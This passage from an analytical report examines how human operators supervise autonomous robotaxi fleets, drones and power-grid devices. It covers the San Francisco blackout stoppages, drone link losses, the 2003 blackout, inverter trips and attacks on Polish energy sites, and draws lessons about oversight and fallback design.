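The participants in these experiments ranged from people who had just watched a short video to professionals with decades of experience.

| Experiment | Participants | Preparation |
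|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues | 34 people recruited online | A five-minute video and a short practice |
| Walker and colleagues | 21 people from the Pittsburgh area | A short explanation and ten minutes' training |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 students, officer cadets and serving officers, nine with piloting experience | 90 to 120 minutes' training and a qualifying test |
| Adams and colleagues | Two developers of the system | Four years on the project and several hours a week with the interface |
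| Thompson and colleagues | Ten working air traffic controllers with 4 to 31 years' experience | A briefing and practice scenarios, but no earlier work with unmanned aircraft |

Trained operators would probably lose less time than novices to unfamiliar controls, so the absolute numbers from the first three experiments may be too pessimistic. The OFFSET result may be too optimistic, because its commanders had helped to build the system. A company hiring operators for a robotaxi fleet can't expect them to know the software that well. The controllers were the participants most like the people who would do the job, but there were only ten of them.

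Comparisons within an experiment should transfer to trained operators better than absolute limits do. Walker and colleagues' participants searched with and without the predictive display, so their inexperience affected both results. A trained operator would probably also benefit from the display, though perhaps by a different amount.

The participants in these experiments also knew that something would soon go wrong, a difference from the real job that training can't remove. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had to replan 7 or 13 times in half an hour, or once every two to four minutes, and in Hunt and colleagues' experiment a drone vanished in every clip. Someone who supervises a reliable fleet at night may wait weeks for the first real emergency, and is unlikely to be as alert when it comes.

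## Robotaxi fleets that lost timely support

Robotaxi companies have had to handle real emergencies outside experiments. The best documented happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in much of the city. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, waited at junctions for remote staff to answer them. In 2022, cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise lost contact with a company server in the same city. In Wuhan, on 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the streets.

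### The San Francisco blackout

The first power cut that Saturday began at about 9:40 am, according to CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power*. A substation fire that afternoon made the outage much worse, and by 3 pm about 30% of the city had no electricity.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But when a car is uncertain, it may first request advice or confirmation from a *remote assistant*, a person at the centre, while keeping control of its own movement. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, Waymo (2026) explained that the car waits until an assistant has dealt with its request.

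According to the filing, the cars had no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or recall them to depots more quickly. It had already been recalling some since about 3 pm because its own buildings had lost power. Mission Local (2025) reported that the public learned of the suspension shortly after 7 pm. Service resumed on Sunday, except where the power was still out.

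SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that a Waymo car was blocking traffic when the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm. Firefighters had to move the car to make room for other crews. This happened before the surge of requests at 5 pm, so the surge can't explain every blocked street.

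### What the 1,593 stoppages measure

The regulator counts a *stoppage event* when a car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help, for example from a remote assistant. Waymo's fleet had 1,593 such events in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Some accounts report the number of stoppages as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 stalled. According to Waymo's filing, a total of 829 of its cars drove in the area during those hours, so there were almost two stoppages per car on average.

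Waymo objects that the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that only an expert review could establish whether a particular car needed help. That is fair, but the count also leaves out waits of less than two minutes and doesn't show how long the cars stood. At two minutes each, the 1,593 stoppages add up to 53 hours, and the real total could be several times higher.

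Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage had happened at a different one of these signals, about 5,400 crossings would have involved no two-minute wait, so the cars could evidently handle most dark signals. However, neither the post nor the filing gives the number of crossings that needed a confirmation, which would show how much the fleet depended on the centre.

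After over 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA reports at least 63 of these manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars in 62 cases and that first responders moved a car in two. The city's records show at least four cases in which first responders moved a car. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way and weren't blocking anyone.

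### Emergency services on hold

The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than on an average day. Most of the extra calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, but some did. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The agency considers these figures incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

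The most serious delay the city describes involved an ambulance:

- At 5:14 pm, a dispatcher sent it to an address near Natoma Street and 7th Street. A disabled Waymo stopped it on the way.
- At 5:28 pm, staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders and asked the company to move the car.
- At 5:55 pm, they called again to ask when a field team would arrive.

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not record how the delay affected the patient or how much of it another route would have avoided.

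Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. The other 30 calls averaged less than three and a half minutes, so the 53-minute call that most news reports quote was not typical. But even during a three-minute hold, a dispatcher can't answer other calls.

The hotline mattered because people in the street knew things the centre did not. When a fire broke out in Chinatown at 5:32 pm, the city immediately told robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and repeated the message five minutes later. A Waymo then blocked one of the fire crews anyway. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo himself at 5:46 pm, the first of five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside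 Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis*.

The mayor's phone gave the city a second channel that bypassed the hotline's queue, but it can carry only a handful of messages an evening. The city had warning of the problem from an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response, and the company again acted only after the mayor sent a text.

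### Was it the network, the staff or the cars?

Three explanations have circulated, and they call for different remedies.

Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson blamed some of the delay on the power cut's "impact on local connectivity" (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, 2025). Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In a blog post the next day, Waymo mentioned only a surge of requests and a backlog, and it did not mention mobile networks when it answered the regulator's questions about the blackout either.

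Network trouble is unlikely to have been the main cause, though it probably made things worse in places. A disconnected fleet could not have flooded the centre with requests. Waymo also reports that it directed the cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves, which would have been difficult without a working link to most of them. The published evidence does not show whether the answer to any particular stopped car was lost or late.

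Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43, according to a company letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. KQED reported 70 as the number Waymo employs, rather than the number on duty. The letter dates from February 2026, so the number on duty on the night of the blackout may have been different.

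Messages normally take a median of about 150 milliseconds each way between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At a supervisors' hearing in March, San Francisco politicians questioned the use of operators in the Philippines during a local emergency. Delay is a weak reason to object in this case, though there may be good ones, because the half-second round trip is less than 0.5% of a two-minute stop. The car spent the rest of the stop waiting in the queue and then for an assistant to look at the junction. An assistant near the junction would have had the same queue.

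Waymo writes that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. Both statements may be true of an ordinary day, but they don't describe the cars at dark signals that had to wait for a person. As the queueing example in the previous section showed, the average wait on a quiet day is a poor guide to waits during a surge.

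Waymo introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars, out of what its blog post calls "an abundance of caution". The company says they worked during smaller outages. On the evening of 20 December, hundreds of cars met the same unfamiliar situation, so their requests were highly correlated. Waymo has since changed the software so that cars send fewer requests during a blackout, which suggests that it now considers many of them unnecessary.

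Waymo states in its letter that its cars can drive on and find a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. But a car waiting in a queue for an assistant has not lost contact. Its link may be perfect, with heartbeats arriving on time, while nobody answers its request. This could explain why cars with a fallback for outages still waited in junctions, although Waymo has not described exactly what triggers the fallback. An obvious remedy would be to put a time limit on the request, so that a car without an answer after, say, 20 seconds starts to look for a place out of the traffic.

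The backlog formed because too few assistants were available for many cautious cars, and what the cars did while they waited caused the harm. More assistants would have shortened the queue, but the wait would also have done less harm if the cars had behaved better during it.

### When should the company have suspended service?

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in Waymo's cars. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. In his view, Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

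Waymo says the problems began at about 5 pm, which would mean it took 55 minutes to act. The city says they began before 2:30 pm. If Waymo had started to clear the streets at 3 pm, when it was already recalling cars for its own reasons, the ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm would probably have met fewer Waymo cars.

The decision was less obvious at the time. The Voice of San Francisco reports from the hearing that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. Waymo also wanted passengers to reach their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress. Even after a suspension, hundreds of cars have to drive through junctions with no lights to reach depots, some of which may have no power. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, when cars that were already stuck or still returning to depots continued to get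 in the way.

This supports Koopman's position. If clearing a fleet takes two hours, the company has to decide whether to suspend service two hours before the streets become impassable, when the evidence is weaker. It will then sometimes suspend service for a power cut that ends in 20 minutes. The company would lose some fares, but that seems minor compared with blocking a fire engine.

It is also unclear who decided to suspend service. Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road immediately, and that the company complied. In its filing, Waymo attributes the suspension to street conditions. The mayor's first published text came nine minutes before the suspension.

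### Backup operators, or a fleet that acts as one

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations. She said the government needs to make sure "there's backup remote operations when there's some kind of catastrophic failure" (Cyprus Mail, 2025). She also said that blackouts are not unusual, since California loses power all the time.

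A backup centre would have helped with the queue in San Francisco if it had additional staff. Waymo already has some redundancy, with software that passes work from a failed centre to the others, but this doesn't help when every centre is busy. A backup centre also can't help a car whose only mobile mast has lost power. Cummings and Koopman both propose that companies should have to meet additional conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. This seems right, because a larger fleet can have more cars stuck at the same junction.

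In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes from the photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may have to release such cars in a particular order, because if car A is in front of car B, responding to B first achieves nothing. Smith doubts that this is easy with a system that treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger whole.

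Before Waymo published its explanation, he offered three possible causes and labelled them as speculation. The wireless network might have failed. The system for sorting, queuing and assigning requests might have been inadequate, making the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. Or the cars might have rejected advice from the assistants that arrived in time.

Waymo's later account fits the queue better than the other two, but doesn't rule them out. Its cars can reject advice, but they don't always do so when they should. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant's answer reached the car, but acting on it was unsafe. Hurrying assistants to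 clear a backlog may lead to more wrong answers like this.

Smith also criticizes the industry's standard definition of the minimal risk condition, the stopped state that should reduce the risk. He has argued for years that the definition should set a minimum requirement. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in the class of systems that depend on a person to take over, whatever its maker calls it.

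Waymo's account of the blackout has changed with its audience. It told the regulator that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. A month later, at the hearing, its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, admitted that "absolutely we did not perform well" in communicating with the city, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* (2026).

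### What Waymo has changed

According to the filing, a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so the company can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals and reduces the number of confirmation requests they send. At the hearing, Waymo added that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

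The regional mark addresses the cause of the backlog and is probably the most valuable of these changes. But it has to reach the cars over the same mobile network that a blackout can damage. A car that loses contact before the mark arrives will still need confirmation and will have no way to get it. The company should therefore send the mark early, or let a car infer a blackout on its own after three dark signals in a row.

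Waymo also said it had improved staffing for large incidents, though Cooper could not say how many staff it had added. The fire department and the emergency department had both asked Waymo to connect the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' software, but Cooper did not commit to doing so. A state law requires companies, by 1 July 2026, to put first responders through to a person within 30 seconds.

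Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, describes a different safeguard in its own letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available before requests for help start to queue. This works when a surge builds over an hour, but not when all the traffic lights fail in the same minute, because the cars are already on the road.

All seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their fleets need help. Aurora and Tesla also gave no figures for delay. Among the other companies, reported average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst-case delay any of them gave was half a second.

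### Cruise in 2022

Three years before the blackout, robotaxis had stopped in San Francisco because of a fault in the operator's own systems. In July 2022, Wired reported from internal messages that nearly 60 Cruise cars had stopped over about 90 minutes on the night of 28 June, after losing contact with a company server. In May that year, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes, during which its staff could not see where the cars were.

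The streets had power on those nights, and the cars could presumably still find a mobile network. A second phone contract in every car would not have helped. Neither would a hundred more operators, because the same server would have fed all their screens, which makes this a correlated failure. When the cars lost contact with the centre, they stopped where they were, which was the wrong response for nearly 60 cars in one city.

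### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Much less is certain about Wuhan, where at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped, some in the fast lanes of busy roads. The police attributed this to a "system malfunction". Press reports said the cars had lost contact with the cloud, but the police statement does not confirm this. Accounts also conflict on whether there were collisions or injuries and on how soon the service resumed, so none of these details is reliable enough to support a conclusion.

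A "system malfunction" could mean at least three things. The cars may have lost the link to the centre and stopped, as their fallback requires. The link may have worked while all the cars had the same onboard software fault. Or the centre may have sent them a faulty instruction, in which case the override worked as designed and caused the problem.

The cars' logs would probably show why they stopped. If each car stopped at the same interval after its last valid message from the centre, a timeout stopped them. If messages kept arriving until after the cars had braked, a lost link did not cause the stop, and an engineer would look for a stop command or a new software version among the last things the cars received. The cause matters because a longer timeout would help with a brief loss of contact, do nothing about a software fault, and be dangerous if the centre had good reason to stop the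 cars.

A car stopped in a fast lane is unsafe, whatever the cause. If a fleet's cars brake in their lane when they lose support, a central fault lasting only seconds can leave a car as a hazard there until someone collects it.

### How each case fares against the four premises

| Premise | San Francisco, 2025 | Cruise, 2022 | Wuhan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre knows of the hazard | Partly: it saw the requests, but heard late about blocked emergency vehicles | No, at least in May, when staff could not see the cars | Unknown |
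| It decides in time | No, for the cars that waited in the backlog | It had little to decide with | Unknown |
| The decision reaches the agent in time | Mostly, with some delays from the local network | No | No, if the press explanation is right |
| What the agent then does is safe | Usually once it had an answer, often not while it waited | No, the cars stopped in the street | No, for those in fast lanes |

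The events in San Francisco mainly tested the second premise, which better radios do not help to meet. Waymo's assistants could answer a car's questions and suggest paths, but they could not drive it out of the way. The company does have a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car at 2 miles per hour from a high-speed road onto the shoulder, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. When a car was stuck in a junction in Chinatown, the last resort was for someone to reach it on foot.

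The fourth premise failed in all three cases, at least for some cars. The backlog would have been only an inconvenience for passengers if the Waymos had waited at the kerb, and Cruise's cars would have caused less of the disruption Wired reported if they had pulled over.

### The outages nobody reported

These cases became known because cars blocked streets and people filmed them. A fleet that loses contact for five minutes, pulls over neatly and then drives on doesn't make the news. If a company has 20 outages in a year and its cars cope with 19 of them, the newspapers will report only the one they failed in, and someone who reads only the newspapers can't tell this fleet from one that fails every time.

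Waymo said its confirmations worked during smaller outages, but it gave no dates or numbers, so the remark is weak evidence of such successes. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell asked Zoox whether the blackout had affected its cars and received no answer. In March 2026, a mobile outage in San Francisco cut off or delayed emergency calls for customers of several networks (Mission Local, 2026). This outage may be more instructive than the blackout because it affected phones rather than traffic lights. If the robotaxis carried on normally that afternoon, that would be good evidence for their fallback. An absence of complaints would not be enough to show that the fallback worked, because the cars may have had another network or been driving on streets the outage missed.

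SFMTA thinks first responders probably moved more stranded cars than they documented. It can't see the detailed stoppage records that Waymo sends the state regulator, because Waymo claims they are confidential, so it can't tell how long each car stood or whether it stood outside a fire station.

A useful record would start from outages rather than complaints. For every loss of contact or unanswered request longer than, say, ten seconds, a company would log where the car was, what it did, how long it took to get out of traffic, and whether anyone had to fetch it. Companies probably already have most of this data.

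## Accident and incident reports on drones and power grids

Robotaxi companies keep most of their records of stoppages private, but when a drone crashes or a power grid fails, official investigators often publish what the human operators could see, which commands they gave and what the machines did on their own. Military drones are a partial exception, because much of the public record about them consists of statements to the press.

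### Two military drones that flew on

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, its operators lost contact with it. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should have made it return to the airfield immediately. Instead, it flew 23 miles in the wrong direction, into restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control after about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, by switching to another ground control station.

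The published accounts blame software but disagree about what it did. FlightGlobal quotes the Navy as saying that an anomaly allowed the aircraft not to follow its program. IEEE Spectrum reports that a software issue caused the initial loss of control, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. A single fault may have both cut the link and disabled the return program. If there were two faults, the one in the return program could have gone unnoticed on every earlier flight, because such a program runs only when the link fails.

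The military can override a drone without a communications link by shooting it down, though this is a poor option above a city. Fighters were nearly sent after the Navy's Fire Scout. The year before, the US Air Force had to shoot down a Reaper drone in Afghanistan, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010).

The second case began on 31 January 2017, when soldiers at Fort Huachuca in Arizona lost contact with a Shadow, a 450-pound fixed-wing drone. Army Times reports that they searched but didn't find it, and that the Army concluded it had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby. Nine days later, a hiker found it in a tree in Colorado, more than 600 miles away. According to Fortune (2017), its normal range is 77 miles, and it must have climbed above 12,000 feet to clear several mountain ranges.

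The Shadow can fly for eight or nine hours. It would cover 600 miles in that time at an average speed of about 70 miles per hour, so it may well have flown until its fuel ran out. The Army announced an investigation, but the press reports from that month give no cause. They don't establish whether the drone had a fallback that failed or was following a wrong one.

The Army mistakenly concluded that the drone had crashed. When a drone stops sending signals, its operator can't tell from the silence alone whether it has crashed or is flying across three states. An operator who assumes it has crashed has no reason to warn air traffic controllers that it may still be in the air.

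### A drone show with a working link

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 small drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The pilot could still communicate with the drones when the danger began. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), a report by Australia's transport safety investigators, reconstructs the flight largely from a recording of the pilot's screen.

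Each drone followed its own preloaded path, as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours, and had no sensors for avoiding them. The pilot could order the whole swarm to hold position, land or return, but having all the drones return at once would probably have made many of them collide.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command |
| 18:30:25 | The wind speed on the screen reaches the drones' limit of 8 metres per second |
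| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts to move towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders it to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | The pilot repeats the order, and it reaches every connected drone |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The screen therefore showed the wind at its limit 46 seconds before the swarm left the launch area. Neither the pilot nor the copilot knew that the software had a wind display, and it gave no alarm. Both said they would have ended the show if they had noticed the reading.

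They did see a growing list of errors. Most of these meant that a drone was out of position, which the software classed as information to monitor. That makes sense for one drone that has drifted a metre, but at the worst point 397 drones reported the same error at once, which strongly suggests a shared cause. A display that counted identical errors across the fleet would have made this easier to recognise.

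The drones received the command to hold position but could not stay airborne. The wind had reached 18.5 metres per second, more than twice their limit, and the motors could not provide enough lift even at full power. ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to automatic failsafe modes. But according to its detailed analysis, most drones were still in hold mode when contact ended, so they probably lost contact because they were falling into the harbour.

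After that, safety depended on keeping people away. At least 11 drones crossed the *geofence*, a programmed boundary. A drone that crosses it tries to return and, if it cannot, shuts off its motors. The crew had left an exclusion zone of 47 to 54 metres around the geofence, although the company's table required 70 metres for a show at that height. The ATSB calculated that a wind of twice the limit would have required a zone more than 100 metres wide.

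The company has since added test flights to measure the wind, as well as several go/no-go points during the launch. In 2023, the pilot had only a veto, because the swarm moved off unless the pilot intervened. If the swarm now waits for approval at each point, the company has replaced that veto with a required confirmation. Waiting uses some battery because the drones hover above the launch site, but it lasts only a few seconds.

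At a drone show in Sydney on 25 May 2026, 89 of 1,000 drones came down, including six that landed on boardwalks and a bridge (Cove, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*). The operator, Skymagic, said an unexpected change in the radio environment after take-off made the drones' positions less accurate and triggered their failsafe procedures (DroneXL, 2026). ATSB (2026) records no injuries and expects to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026, so Skymagic's explanation remains unconfirmed.

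### How often does a drone lose its link?

None of the investigations or press reports on these cases gives a rate of lost links or the share of fallbacks that worked. An Army spokeswoman did tell KJZZ (2017) that the Shadow's loss of contact was "not typical", and Engadget called such incidents rare. As with the robotaxis, uneventful outages are missing from the record.

Accident counts alone don't show how often drones lose their link or how often their fallback then works. Suppose two fleets each fly 100,000 hours and have five accidents after losing a link. The first loses a link every 100 hours, or 1,000 times, so its fallback works 99.5% of the time. The second loses a link every 1,000 hours, or 100 times, so its fallback works only 95% of the time. The second fleet would have many more accidents if it moved somewhere with poor radio coverage.

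Operators would also have to agree on what counts as a lost link. If one operator counts every two-second dropout and another counts only silences of more than a minute, the first will report far more successes because most of its links recover before the fallback is needed. Even with a common definition, it takes about 3,000 lost links without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a fallback fails less than once in 1,000 times, and a small fleet may never have that many.

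### The 2003 blackout

In a power grid, the central operator works in a control room, and many of the agents are *protective relays*. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line. When it detects a fault, it disconnects the line in a fraction of a second, without a command from the control room.

According to BTW Media, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, failed at about 14:14 on 14 August 2003. The operators didn't notice because they also received no alarms when the grid was healthy. A heartbeat, a regular signal that the software is still running, could have alerted them to the failure.

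*August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how FirstEnergy lost three major lines in 36 minutes. Each line touched an overgrown tree and short-circuited, so the relays were right to disconnect it. But its power then moved to the remaining lines, which became hotter and sagged lower. The first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load, the second 88% and the third 93%.

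A nuclear plant, a neighbouring utility and the regional coordinators all telephoned FirstEnergy's operators about possible problems. When the neighbouring utility reported that a line had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because it didn't match his own system. Outside reports are of little use if operators trust a broken display more. The company's computer staff had meanwhile restarted the main server, but nobody told them about the missing alarms until 15:42.

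FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers in an emergency. The Los Angeles Times article *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The operators didn't do this because they didn't know about the emergency.

The loss of another line, Sammis-Star, then set off a cascade that left 50 million people without power (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*). Relays can spread a disturbance like this even if no more lines touch trees. One common type divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio indicates a fault. An overloaded line in a weakened grid can also have a low ratio. If the voltage falls by 10% and the current rises by 50%, the ratio falls by 40%,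 and the relay may disconnect an intact line. Its load then moves to the next line, where another relay applies the same rule.

Other local rules might have contained the problem. Some utilities use devices that automatically disconnect a few customers when voltage falls too low, which reduces the load on the remaining lines. Northern Ohio had few such devices. It had some devices that reacted to low frequency, but the early symptoms there were overloaded lines and falling voltage.

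### The Blue Cut fire

Solar plants feed power into the grid through *inverters*, which convert direct current from the panels into alternating current. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a transmission line. Protective equipment disconnected the line within about 42 milliseconds, as it should. Solar plants across a wide area still cut their output by a total of 1,178 megawatts, although the fault had not disconnected any of them.

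The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of North American grids, traces about 700 of the 1,200 megawatts of solar power lost to a false measurement. The inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the grid's frequency fell below 57 hertz. Their software calculated that it had, although the actual frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.

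A full wave on a 60-hertz grid takes 16.7 milliseconds, so the inverters had to react to less than one wave. A short circuit can suddenly shift the wave's timing. In a simplified calculation, a shift of φ degrees during a measurement of t seconds changes the apparent frequency by

φ/(360t).

If the wave slips back by 11 degrees within 10 milliseconds, the frequency appears to drop from 60 hertz to about 57, although the grid's true frequency has hardly changed.

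Another 450 megawatts or so was lost because inverters stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below 90% of normal, as many inverters do. They took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 megawatts or so shut down to protect equipment from excessive current, for reasons the manufacturers had yet to explain.

No operator could have overridden the inverters in time. The utility's monitoring system took a reading about every four seconds, and the inverters disconnected faster than that. Operators at the control centre could only bring in other power stations to replace the lost output.

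The inverters reacted alike partly because their manufacturers had interpreted a reliability standard in the same way. The standard listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz, which manufacturers took to mean that an inverter *must* disconnect at that frequency. NERC recommended clarifying that an inverter *may* disconnect there if it needs to protect itself, but does not have to.

The manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting at low frequency and two seconds at high frequency, long enough for a false reading to pass. But waiting is not always better. NERC's simulations suggested that one fault could briefly lower the voltage at 7,200 megawatts of inverters. Those inverters would have to restore their output within five seconds to keep the frequency from falling so far that customers lose power.

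Correcting one setting has not solved the wider problem. WECC, the reliability organisation for the western grid, lists four similar disturbances in 2024. In the largest, the grid lost 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power after a fault that its protection had cleared normally.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms, deliberately cutting the farms' communications with grid companies, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. The companies could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

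Each farm's substation has a *remote terminal unit*, which sends measurements to the grid company and receives its commands. At most of the farms, the attackers installed corrupted software that made this unit restart endlessly. At others, they deleted its files. A backup mobile connection could not help where it ended at the same damaged unit as the main connection. The turbines and solar panels kept generating power because generation did not depend on the unit.

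Many farms failed together because they had the same weaknesses. The attackers used factory-set passwords to get into many of the devices, and companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts across sites. The attackers also changed passwords and network addresses to delay repairs, which made this outage much harder to end than an ordinary loss of signal.

The result supports letting a generator keep running when it loses contact, but it was not a severe test because CERT Polska says the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The attackers' access also created a risk that generation would be interrupted. In two cases, they disabled protective relays, which are part of what makes it safe for a farm to keep running.

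CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. The attackers entered a wind farm's network through its internet-accessible firewall. They then logged in to a mobile router and used it to reach the private mobile network that the grid company uses for remote control. There, they found a controller at the plant that still had its default password. They switched several of the plant's controllers to "stop" and locked them with a new password, which shut down a steam turbine. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

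The machines received the stop command in time and obeyed it, but unauthorized people had sent it. An override therefore also needs a way to verify its sender, and every new channel for overrides is another route for attackers. CERT Polska recommends preventing devices on such private networks from contacting each other unless they need to, and treating the network as untrusted.

### When local action helps and when it spreads the disturbance

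| Case | What the centre could see | What it could command | What the agents did alone | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Scout | Too little is public to say | Nothing for about 30 minutes | Flew the wrong way | Delivery and safe behaviour |
| Shadow | Nothing after losing contact | Nothing | Flew on and crashed | Knowledge, delivery and safe behaviour |
| Melbourne | Wind and errors, which the crew did not interpret correctly | Hold, land or return | Followed their paths into stronger wind | Knowledge, timely decision and safe behaviour |
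| 2003 blackout | Little without alarms, apart from telephone calls | Disconnecting customers | Relays disconnected lines | Knowledge |
| Blue Cut | Readings every four seconds | Replacement power, but only afterwards | Inverters stopped supplying power | Timely decision and safe behaviour |
| Polish farms | Nothing from the affected farms | Nothing | Kept generating | Knowledge and delivery |

The Polish farms and the Californian inverters both acted without instructions from a central operator. Cutting 30 communication links caused no loss of electricity from the farms, because no rule made them stop when contact failed. The inverters did have a rule that made them stop, and a single short circuit triggered it in many places at once. Such a rule can endanger the grid even if every device follows it correctly.

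In 2003, the lines failed in sequence, and each loss made the next more likely. Suppose each disconnected line causes an average of R further lines to disconnect. If R is below 1 and stays constant, one initial failure leads to an average total of

1/(1 − R)

disconnected lines. That is 2 lines if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R reaches 1, the average has no limit until the network runs out of lines or splits apart. In a real grid, R rises as the remaining lines take on more load, which is why operators need to act early.

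A designer can therefore ask how one agent's fallback changes conditions for the others. When a device disconnects some customers because the voltage is low, the voltage elsewhere tends to recover, so fewer devices need to act. But when a generator disconnects because the frequency is low, the frequency falls further and more generators may follow. This can produce the simultaneous fallback that designers try to avoid by staggering their agents.

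### What the reports leave out

Investigators rarely have complete evidence. In Melbourne, the manufacturer analysed flight logs only from drones that had not been under water, although most of the swarm had been. The attackers in Poland erased records, and the plant's staff deleted more when they reset its controllers to restore heat production. The staff at first blamed a contractor's engineers working there, so the attack might have been recorded as a maintenance error. If the hiker in Colorado had not found the Shadow, its loss might still be considered an ordinary crash near its base.

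Most accidents also have several causes, and the one people remember may not be the most useful to fix. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, rather than to causes such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line. In Melbourne, a strong-wind alarm would probably have helped, but so would a test flight beforehand. The company's current wind plan already included a test flight as an option, but the pilot didn't know about it.

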